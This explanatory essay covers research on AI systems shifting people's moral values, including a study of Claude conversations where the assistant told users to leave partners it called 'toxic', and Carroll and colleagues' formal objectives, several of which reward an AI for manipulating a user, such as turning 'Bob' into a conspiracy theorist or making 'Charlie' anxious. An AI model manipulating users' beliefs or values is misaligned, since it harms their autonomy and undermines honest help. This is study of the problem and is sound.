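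Even if the chatbot caused the whole effect, it may not have changed anyone's values. A person could become more lenient towards the manager by giving family loyalty more weight, or could keep the same values and decide that the relative might improve. The researchers also chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move either way. The conversations had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved. A change in values would probably have affected both ratings, although Teng and colleagues respond that punishment is a different kind of judgment and that they didn't tell the chatbot to change it. The participants' average age was 23. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting attitude change mainly among people up to 30, so older adults might have moved less.

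People rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that they didn't notice the persuasion. Noticing may not help much, since people's attitudes shifted in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments even when the researchers had warned them that the assistant was biased.

### When people ask an AI what is right

In all of these experiments, the researchers determined which way the AI would push. In ordinary use, people often ask for a verdict themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely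 technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several measures. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment, which takes three forms. In *reality distortion*, a person comes to hold inaccurate beliefs. In *value judgment distortion*, they make judgments that are not true to their own values. In *action distortion*, they act against their values. The researchers use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, not passing preferences. In their example of a distorted value judgment, a person thinks a forest matters, but an AI pressures them, without their realising it, into the view that economic needs should come first.

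A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. A conversation has potential for value judgment distortion if the user lets the AI make moral judgments for them. Regularly asking the AI whether one is a good person counts as moderate potential, and telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe. Distortion is *actual* only if the user ends up with a judgment that conflicts with their own values. This may not happen even when the potential is severe, because the AI might give the same verdict the user would have reached alone. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who has great power over what a patient believes and does but may use it as the patient would want.

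Anthropic found that severe potential for distortion was rare, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations for value judgments, 1 in 1,300 for reality and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Including moderate cases raises the figure for value judgments to roughly 1 in 190. Rates varied greatly by topic, with moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a typical severe case, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these judgments and rarely pushed back.

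Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found no actual value judgment distortion, but they point out that their method could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation.

The method would also miss real changes in a person's values, which matter most for a value check. Someone whose values had changed would have nothing to regret, because the AI's verdict would fit their new values. The researchers define a value judgment as distorted when it departs from the person's values, so their definition works best when those values have stayed the same.

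Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about personal topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, although the rise was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it. People may also have become more comfortable confiding in an AI, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed because better models give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. The data can't separate these explanations.

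Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential than to conversations in general, for each of the three forms (reality, value judgment and action distortion). The classifier did find signs of actual value judgment or action distortion in this sample, and approval of those conversations was below average. This is partly by definition, since regret was one of the signs. Users who showed signs of actual reality distortion still gave above-average ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, but developers who train on such ratings could end up rewarding influence.

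Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, such as a direct ruling on a moral question the user had handed over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the highest-scoring one from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew. It would have risen if the model tended to score such answers higher than others, and fallen if it scored them lower. The program that labelled answers as disempowering was noisy, and the prompts were not typical of real use. Still, the result suggests that training with this preference model would neither strongly encourage disempowering answers nor eliminate them.

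### What months of use might do

These studies show that AI systems can change opinions in the short run and that part of the change can last for weeks. They don't show a lasting change in how people weigh the things they care about. Testing for that would require following people's moral or political values through months of ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, but both measured well-being and psychological health.

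Results from single conversations can't fill the gap, because they fit very different long-run outcomes. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points and 4 of those points are left after a month, roughly as with GPT-4o, and suppose the person has a similar conversation every month. If whatever is left keeps shrinking to 40% of its size each month, then a month after the twelfth conversation the total shift will be

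4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … ≈ 6.7 points.

If the 4 points are permanent, the total will be 12 × 4 = 48 points. Both calculations assume that the person responds to the twelfth conversation as much as to the first, which is doubtful. But a follow-up after one month would give the same result in either case.

Books, schools and friends change people too, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks influence is wrong in itself. GPT-4 without personal information was about as persuasive as an ordinary debating opponent, and some of the changes AI caused were improvements, such as fewer people believing conspiracy theories. Americans in the General Social Survey were exposed to advertising, news and arguments with relatives, yet few of their attitudes showed lasting change over four years. AI influence might fade or cancel out in the same way. But it might cancel out less, because a person's friends disagree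 with one another, while millions of people may be talking to the same model.

AI differs from these other influences, though, because people use a value check to decide whether to trust an AI system, and the system may have helped to shape the values it is checked against. People don't decide whether to trust a novel by testing how well it matches its readers' values. This difference doesn't depend on how strong or harmful AI's influence is.

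## Whose judgment should count when a person or a society changes its mind?

An examiner who knew exactly what someone valued at 25, 45 and 65 would still have to decide which set to use as the reference values. Philosophers have mostly asked which values should guide a decision that will affect someone for decades, when their values may change along the way. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child, partly because becoming a parent might change what he cared about. Different philosophers have argued for using the values of the present self, an earlier self, a later self, or all of them together.

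### The present self

The ordinary view is that people should act on what they value now. Parfit (1984) defends a version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all the desires they have over their whole life.

Parfit supposes that for fifty years his strongest desire has been to help save Venice, whether or not he goes on caring about it, and that he has paid regularly into a fund. Then a new passion replaces this one. If desires count equally no matter when he has them, and lasting ones count for more, he may have to keep paying until he dies, although he will never again want to. Parfit also says that from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet. Few people would think this gives him a reason to write poems now, when he no longer wants to.

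Future values cause a similar problem. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values risk and strong emotions expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he weighted his present and future values equally, he would have to give what he now finds contemptible as much weight as what he now finds worthwhile. Parfit thinks this is irrational and perhaps impossible. People can say they used to believe something or may stop believing it, but they can't sincerely say that it is true and that they don't believe it. Expecting to grow wiser makes no difference, because anyone who already thinks a particular later view is better justified has in effect adopted it.

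The main objection to counting only present values is that it puts a lot of trust in what someone thinks today. Parfit admits that it may be arrogant to assume that one's present values are the most likely to be right. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, then lost interest two weeks ago and took up particle physics. Counting only her present values would give her two weeks of interest in physics more weight than her years of wanting to be a musician.

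Every self is the present self in its own time, so the argument for favoring the present self supports this year's values this year and different ones five years from now. An examiner who accepts it should use current values at each test, but the argument doesn't show whether a system that passes today will deserve trust later.

### The earlier self

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On his orders, his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begs them to untie him. Hardly anyone thinks they should have untied him.

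Parfit thinks such cases don't show that earlier values have special authority, because the Sirens' song clouds Odysseus's judgment. Pettigrew makes a similar distinction between two people who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified, and Pettigrew thinks he is probably giving in to temptation and still holds his old values. Brenda found God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* when she thought she had many years to live, so her request reflects a real change. An examiner could discount Bill's last-minute answers without giving past values any authority.

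In Parfit's harder case, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as gone and of the older man as a corrupted successor. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

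The best argument for the wife's refusing is loyalty to the young man who asked for the promise. But the person who receives a promise can normally waive it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can refuse only if her husband has in some sense become a different self. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural, but he accepts that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. An examiner who gave authority to earlier selves would need such criteria to tell a new self from an ordinary change of mind.

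Doctors face a similar problem with advance directives, in which people say what treatment they would want if they lost the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed very happy. Suppose that, while well, she had asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought doctors should follow this request because she made it with a view of her whole life that she could no longer form. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that following it would sacrifice a contented patient to the opinions of someone who couldn't have known what that patient's life would be like.

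Pettigrew defends the weaker claim that people may give their earlier selves some say. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education, wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish decide the matter. Blandine's past selves also made sacrifices, practising and studying for a life in music, and that study earned her the place to read physics. One could object that the grandmother never abandoned her hopes, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's past selves never abandoned theirs either, but ceased to exist with their values intact. That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks of Blandine as one person who changed her mind.

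### The later self

A later self may know things that an earlier one could not. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Their friends have all done it and would never go back, but say no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that some real choices are similar, such as having a first child or, for someone born deaf, getting a cochlear implant. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way and changes their core preferences.

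Some philosophers think the earlier self can know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reviews arguments that caring for a much younger sibling, or having a good imagination, can teach someone a lot about parenthood. These arguments are weaker for experiences like gaining a new sense.

Even if the later self knows more, it may approve of the change only because of the change. Someone who becomes a vampire, for example, judges being a vampire by a vampire's preferences. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty, and she could avoid the risk by waiting three months to conceive. If she doesn't wait, she will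 probably love the child and be glad that she had that one and no other, but waiting still looks like the better choice. Pettigrew has since discussed the same problem with nudges, which are small changes to how options are presented that steer people's choices. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

Paul advises people to choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. She doesn't conclude that the later self should decide. *Choosing to be changed* objects that her advice neglects moral reasons and a person's practical identity, roughly the commitments through which they understand who they are. Her advice also gives an examiner no reference values to check an AI against, since people with opposite values can be equally curious.

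Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) makes a better case for trusting the later self. Someone who takes a music class in order to love classical music is trying to acquire a value they know they only partly grasp. They accept in advance that their later self, who will grasp it more fully, will be the better judge. But people can aspire to things that turn out to be worthless, and many changes in values happen without anybody working towards them. Pettigrew's Aneri, who is thinking of joining the police, expects the job would make her value conformity more, but she isn't aiming at that.

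Sometimes the choice also determines which later self will exist. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone whose later self will regret either choice. If they marry, they will wish they were single, and if they stay single, they will wish they were married. Bykvist thinks we should consider only how people would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how they would feel about lives they never led.

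*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives a case where this makes a surprising difference. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they are against it, and zero means they are neutral.

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| While living A | 0 | −2 |
| While living B | 8 | 6 |

This person would prefer A to B whichever life they were living. But they would feel neutral about A if they were living A and glad about B if they were living B, so B is better by Bykvist's standard.

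This standard may favour lives in which people have learned to expect little. Bykvist counts only attitudes that are rational and authentically the person's own, which may exclude some of these lowered expectations. But he doubts that idealising attitudes would make a person's possible selves agree, because what someone would want if fully informed still depends on their personality.

### A weighted sum across selves

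Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. He calls it the Aggregate Utility Solution. The person should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Each *s* is a way things might turn out, including what the person will come to value. Pₐ(s) is how likely the person now thinks *s* is if they choose *a*, and Uᵢ(a, s) is how much self *i* values the result. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and can differ from one *s* to another.

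The formula uses only the present self's beliefs, because a reasonable person's present beliefs already take account of what they used to think. Pettigrew argues that values are different, because if one member of a group chose for everyone using only their own values, the others could fairly complain.

Take the person from the earlier example, who weights health and pleasure 0.7 and 0.3 today and will weight them 0.4 and 0.6 in five years. Suppose that five years ago the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and that the future is certain, so there is only one *s*. The choice is again between one unit of health and one of pleasure. If the three selves count equally, the value of health is

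⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.4 ≈ 0.63.

| Weight on past, present and future selves | Health | Pleasure | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.63 | 0.37 | health |
| 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | pleasure |

The AI in that example always chose health, so it would pass with the first set of weights and fail with the second. If the past self has zero weight, the right answer switches to pleasure once the future self's weight exceeds two-thirds. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set the weights. The selves can't set them by voting, because each could favour weights that suit its own values.

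The sum also needs a common scale. If the present and future selves each get a weight of one half, health wins by 0.55 to 0.45. But if the future self cares three times as strongly about everything, pleasure wins by 1.05 to 0.95. We couldn't detect this from the future self's choices, because multiplying all of someone's values by three doesn't change which option they prefer.

Pettigrew himself points out another problem. The total can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. When he divides adoption into cases where Sophie is an introvert and cases where she is an extrovert, its value falls to 0 and the recommendation reverses. But in the 2018 draft, he gets this result by giving Sophie a 50% chance of being an introvert even when her future parent is certain that she is an extrovert. If the parent's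 later beliefs were accurate, both calculations would give 2. Pettigrew also gives a general argument that the two descriptions need not agree, so the problem may remain in other cases.

Parfit's deeper objection is that if I should give weight to my other selves' values because my present ones may be wrong, I should also give weight to the values of other people who are as likely to be right.

### From one person to a society

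A society's later judges are mostly different people from its earlier ones, since much of the change in public opinion comes from younger generations replacing older ones. This makes Pettigrew's sum harder to apply to a society than to a person, even though he treats a person as a group.

The choice of weights becomes a question of fairness when present and future values belong to different people. Parfit asks whether we may impose a hardship on a child for a greater benefit later. Most people think it matters whether that benefit will go to the same child as an adult or to a younger brother. Similarly, a person who ignores their own future values mostly affects themselves, but a generation that ignores its successors' values overrules other people. However, if everyone counts equally and later generations greatly outnumber the present one, the sum will mostly reflect values that nobody alive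 can report.

Earlier generations can't answer questions or release anyone from a promise. In one respect they have a stronger claim than a person's past selves, because they died without changing their minds. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that Parfit can deny that we have reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about without dismissing the desires of the dead. But the dead also never heard later arguments, and giving weight to all their views would mean giving weight to Calhoun's defence of slavery. Pettigrew's argument that we can benefit the dead relies only on values that were permissible for them to hold. Living people would have to decide which values those were, presumably by present standards.

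The argument from experience also changes for a society. A parent can remember being childless, but Americans born after 1865 had never lived in a country with slavery. The people best placed to compare life before and after abolition were those who had lived through both, above all those who had been enslaved.

### Static and dynamic alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues have turned several of these positions into formal objectives for AI systems. More simply, "doing what humans want" can mean two things. A system with *static alignment* keeps pursuing what people wanted when its developers trained it, whereas a system with *dynamic alignment* updates as their wants change. If people came to care much more about animals, only the dynamic system would give animals more weight.

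Under static alignment, an AI follows people's earlier judgment even after they change their minds, while under dynamic alignment it follows the judgment people hold at the time. The main argument for dynamic alignment is that future generations should not have to live by this one's opinions. A fixed goal makes more sense when an attacker is more likely than the public to change the goal, as with a system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste. Dynamic alignment also requires continual information about what people want, which threatens privacy, and the system still has to choose between conflicting wants, such as a person's resolution to exercise every day and their desire, late one evening, only to sleep.

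On the day training ended, a perfect static system and a perfect dynamic one would give the same answers about everything people wanted done that day. A value check could tell them apart only by including questions about what they would do if people changed their minds.

The right response may depend on why people changed their minds. Tan and colleagues distinguish learning from a change in values. If the resident in the car-ban example only learns something new about pollution, an AI can aim at what they would want if well informed, which may not have changed. If the resident's values change, through drift or a deliberate choice, the new preference is no better informed than the old one. Tan and colleagues also doubt that adding up a person's preferences at different times would help. This method doesn't settle how much weight each time should get, and it leaves out the practical unity that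 makes someone one person rather than a series of moments.

Their alternative is to align an AI with norms for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. A general-purpose system has the role of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows someone's values for certain, helps people think through hard choices without choosing for them, and lets their values develop without manipulating or restricting them. People also don't have to give everyone's preferences equal weight when they agree on norms. In judging what is harmful, for example, they might agree to give more say to those whom the harm would affect most.

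Role norms would give an examiner something to test besides whether an AI's values match human values at one point in time. The AI that kept choosing health after its user had come to prefer pleasure would fail for not noticing or asking, and the examiner wouldn't have to decide which preference was better. But role norms change too, and an employer in 1800 would have described a good servant very differently from an employer today. People would also have to agree on which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable, and Tan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to draw that line. The norms also wouldn't settle every conflict between a person's earlier and later selves. If the young Russian had asked a good assistant to help him bind his older self, the assistant would have had a reason to draft the document, out of respect for his values, and a reason to refuse, to leave those values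 free to change.

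## What does the formal theory say about choosing one moment's values as the standard?

Each answer to the question of whose judgment should count can also be given to an AI as an instruction, such as to do what the person wants now, what they wanted at the start, or what they will be glad of at the end. Carroll and colleagues wrote eight such instructions as formulas and worked out what an AI that followed each one perfectly would do in some small examples. All eight had problems: some lead the AI to change people in ways that look plainly wrong, and others are so cautious that the AI's best option is often to do nothing.

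### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the AI collects a reward. The AI tries to collect as much reward as possible over H steps, and H is its *horizon*. In the usual version the reward function never changes. In a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP) it can. A DR-MDP has five parts:

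M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and s is one of them.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in, and θ is one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI, and a is one of them.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the AI takes action a when they are in s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the step in which action a takes the world from s to s′.

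Because T includes θ, an action can change the person as well as the world. Any θ can score any step, so the model can represent people's opinions about times when they will think differently. For example, someone can object today to a future in which an AI has manipulated them into contentment.

A seemingly simpler approach keeps a single reward function and treats the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either commits the AI to judging every step by the person's values at that moment, which is only one of the options, or leaves open which moment's values to use.

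A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, for a practical reason. In this model, a person's reward function is whatever a good learning method would infer from them at that moment, and existing methods also pick up tiredness, hunger and false beliefs. The resident who learns that a car ban would cut pollution more than expected has a new reward function for the ban, even though they value clean air as much as before. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but they doubt that anyone can yet reliably separate the two, as an examiner interested only in values would have to try to do.

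### What counts as influence

To define influence exactly, one has to say exactly how the person would have developed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues use the *inaction policy*, π_noop (short for "no operation"), under which the AI does nothing at every step. The way the person's cognitive state would develop under that policy is the *inaction baseline*. Another policy, π, influences the person if

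P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θ₁ their state one step later, and so on. The two sides differ if π makes any sequence of these states more or less likely than inaction would. In the meal-planning example, the person's weight on health fell from 0.7 to 0.65 in the baseline and to 0.4 under the assistant's policy.

Under this definition, any difference counts as influence, whether or not it is large, welcome or intended. An AI that helps someone stop smoking influences them, and so does one whose random behaviour happens to change their mind. A formula creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that scores highest under it influences the person, even if the AI isn't trying to change anyone.

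### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His scores for one step are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | +10 | −100 |
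| By his values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The scores in each row apply whichever state Bob is in. By his original values, the AI should leave him alone even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while by his later values it should show him the theories even if he stopped believing them.

The best policy by Bob's original values is never to show him the theories, which earns 10 points a step, while the best policy by his later values is always to show them, which earns 100. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if, as in this example, no single policy earns the highest expected total by every θ in Θ. Somebody then has to decide which values to score policies by. If one policy is best by every θ, the examiner doesn't need to choose which moment's values to use as the reference.

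One natural decision is to judge each step by the values Bob has when it happens, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. If rₜ(θ) is the score that cognitive state θ gives to step t, and Σₜ means adding up over all the steps, the AI should maximise the expected value of

Σₜ rₜ(θₜ)

If the AI shows Bob the theories at every step, it scores −100 at the first step because he still has his original values. After that he is a conspiracy theorist, and the AI scores +100 at each step. Over H steps the total is 100(H − 1) − 100, compared with 10H for doing nothing.

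| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the AI does best by immediately turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (A table in the paper's appendix puts the threshold at two steps, which doesn't fit the payoffs.) Bob's original values count only for the one step before the AI replaces them.

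One could defend this result by arguing that, if the scores are accurate, Bob ends up far more satisfied, and that perhaps this looks bad only because we dislike conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues answer that this defence makes two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute: that a person's good over time is a sum of scores, and that 100 points from one self are worth the same as 100 points from another.

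The objection also applies in another of their examples, which doesn't involve conspiracy theories. Suppose a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by five points in either state, so the example is unambiguous. But over three steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences the person against a preference they hold throughout, only because their influenced self gives both actions higher scores.

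Letting each self choose its own scale wouldn't help. If Bob knew the rule, he could raise his objection from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself. The conspiracy theorist he might become could then answer with +10,000, and each could keep raising his number indefinitely.

### The reluctant poet

If later values are so easy to tamper with, the obvious alternative is to ignore them and judge every step by the values the person had at the start. This is *initial reward*:

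Σₜ rₜ(θ₀)

This standard handles Bob well if he starts with his original values. The AI leaves him alone, because every step of influence would score 110 points less than inaction. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, it will work to keep him one. If he loses interest, the AI will draw him back in, against his wishes at that time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, which is lock-in on the scale of one person. Relearning Bob's values every year might not free him, because each year he would ask for more of the same.

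This rule can still give an AI a reason to change people, even though nothing they come to want later can affect the total. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it and no longer want to be one. By Derek's initial values, the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there.

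Derek loses 10 points for every step he spends as a poet, measured by the values he has at that time. The initial-reward formula doesn't include those losses, so the AI would behave the same way if they were 10,000 points a step. A policy that is perfect by someone's initial values can therefore be arbitrarily bad by the values they have later.

In a stranger example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. It has to make him want three units to get him to drink the two he originally wanted. His score then rises from −1 to 0 by his initial values, but it is −5 by his new values because they include his anxiety. Carroll and colleagues admit that this case is implausible, but people do sometimes miss their goals by a predictable margin, and a helper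 who knew that might be tempted to change their goals to compensate.

### Six more formulas

*Final reward* judges the whole history by the values the person has at the end, θ_H:

Σₜ rₜ(θ_H)

The best reason for this rule is that people often understand an experience better when they look back on it. But it gives an AI even more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward does. If the AI shows Bob the theories just once, he finishes as a conspiracy theorist and scores that step at +100, whereas inaction would have earned 10. The AI keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him, presumably so that he recovers his old ambition and approves in retrospect of the years he hated.

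*Natural-shifts reward* uses the values the person would have had at each step if the AI had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × rₜ(θ)

If the person might have developed in several ways, the formula weights each by its probability. This avoids holding someone to their starting values, and it excludes values that the AI itself produced. It would change the result for the meal-planning AI that still chose health over pleasure after five years. That choice would be correct even though the real person now prefers pleasure, because without the AI they would have weighted health at 0.65 by then. The formula also can't count an improvement that goes beyond what would have happened anyway, which is often what people want from a teacher or a therapist. Nor does it prevent the bad outcome in Derek's case, where the AI turns him into a poet because he would have gone on wanting to be one if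 left alone.

*Constrained real-time reward* returns to judging each step by the values of the moment, but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

Σₜ rₜ(θₜ), provided that P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

This condition rules out influence, and so much else that in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing. A real assistant that talks with someone every day could hardly satisfy it, since almost any conversation might change a person slightly.

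A cheaper way to discourage long-term manipulation is to make the AI ignore the future. *Myopic reward* scores only the next step:

rₜ(θₜ)

Bob is safe under this rule if he starts out with his original values, because the first step of influence loses more than it gains. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one. The rule also fails when the benefit of influence comes first and the harm later. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click today but later leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. A myopic recommender chooses the headline every time. No choice of horizon removes every incentive of this kind, and it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. For example, a recommender might pick one video at a time by predicting how long the person will keep watching afterwards. If its developers keep retraining it on the results,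 it can come to behave as though it had planned the whole session.

*Privileged reward* picks one set of values, θ*, as correct and uses it throughout:

Σₜ rₜ(θ*)

Here θ* could be the person's values with known biases removed, or idealised values that nobody holds. If θ* is right and the resulting behaviour is good, there is nothing to object to. But somebody has to choose θ*, and even a good choice doesn't stop the AI from moving the person's values away from it. Derek's case shows this if his ambition is taken as the standard.

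Carroll and colleagues designed the last formula to allow some influence without anyone having to say which kinds are legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop), for every θ in Θ

so that every set of values the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as inaction. This extends a suggestion of Pettigrew's that a nudge is acceptable when people approve of it both before and after. Doing nothing always qualifies, so the full rule, *ParetoUD*, adds a tie-breaker. The AI must choose a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats, where beating means doing better by at least one set of values and no worse by any.

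ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could persuade Taylor to become either. The self who wants to cook and the self who wants to teach disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided self that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI persuade Taylor toward either career but rules out doing nothing. It doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, so it avoids the problem that made real-time reward fail.

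In harder cases the rule permits very little. Bob's original values rate any amount of influence below inaction, so the AI must do nothing. That is the right result for Bob, but the rule requires inaction whenever one possible self objects strongly enough, even a self that only manipulation could have produced. Suppose an AI could teach Bob to check his sources. Bob would welcome this, but the conspiracy theorist he might have become would object, and that objection is enough to block the lessons even though Bob never became one.

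ParetoUD doesn't always protect people either. It lets the AI make Charlie anxious enough to drink two units of water, because each of his possible selves would rather he drank two than one. Each self judges the change by its own fixed standard, so none of them takes into account that Charlie's score, by the values he holds at the time, has fallen from −1 to −5. One could reply that those two scores come from different selves and aren't comparable, but then the rule has no way to count his worry against the change.

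### From objectives to grading rules

Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should optimise, not how to test one. Their formulas can also serve as grading rules for a value check, though the paper doesn't make this claim itself. Under Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment, an AI passes if its behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than ε, and the examiner can measure that shortfall with any of the first seven formulas. ParetoUD needs no ε, since a policy either satisfies it or doesn't.

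Suppose two AIs each spend ten steps with Bob, and ε is 50. The first shows him the theories throughout, and the second leaves him alone. By real-time reward, the first earns the maximum of 800 and passes, while the second earns 100, falls short by 700 and fails. By initial reward, the second earns the maximum of 100 and passes, while the first earns −1,000 and fails. The AIs' behaviour and Bob's scores for it are the same in both tests, so the results differ only because of the grading rule.

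In this table, a rule "wrongly" passes or fails an AI when its verdict conflicts with a judgment that most people would probably share.

| Grading rule | Whose answers count | What it wrongly passes | What it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | An AI that made Bob a conspiracy theorist | An AI that left Bob alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | An AI that showed Bob the theories at every step | An AI that left Bob alone |
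| Initial | The person's at the start | An AI that made Derek a miserable poet | An AI that followed a well-considered change of mind |
| Natural shifts | The person's at each step, as they would have been without the AI | An AI that made Derek a miserable poet | A therapy chatbot that respects values its user gained through therapy |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, if the AI hasn't changed them | An AI that did nothing for someone it could have helped | A tutor that changed its pupil for the better |
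| Myopic | The person's now, about the next step only | A recommender that serves clickbait | A recommender that gives up clicks today to keep its readers' trust |
| Privileged | One set that the examiner chose | An AI that shares the examiner's mistakes | An AI that serves good values the examiner left out |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | An AI that frightened Charlie into drinking more | An AI that taught Bob to check his sources |

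Examiners may be using some of these rules without having chosen them. Recording people's answers once and reusing them for years amounts to applying the initial rule. Asking people again at every test is close to applying the real-time rule, and asking long-term users whether the assistant has been good for them applies the final rule. Examiners can collect all of these answers from real people, which may be why such designs seem natural. The natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD rules depend on how people would have turned out in other circumstances, which examiners could only estimate.

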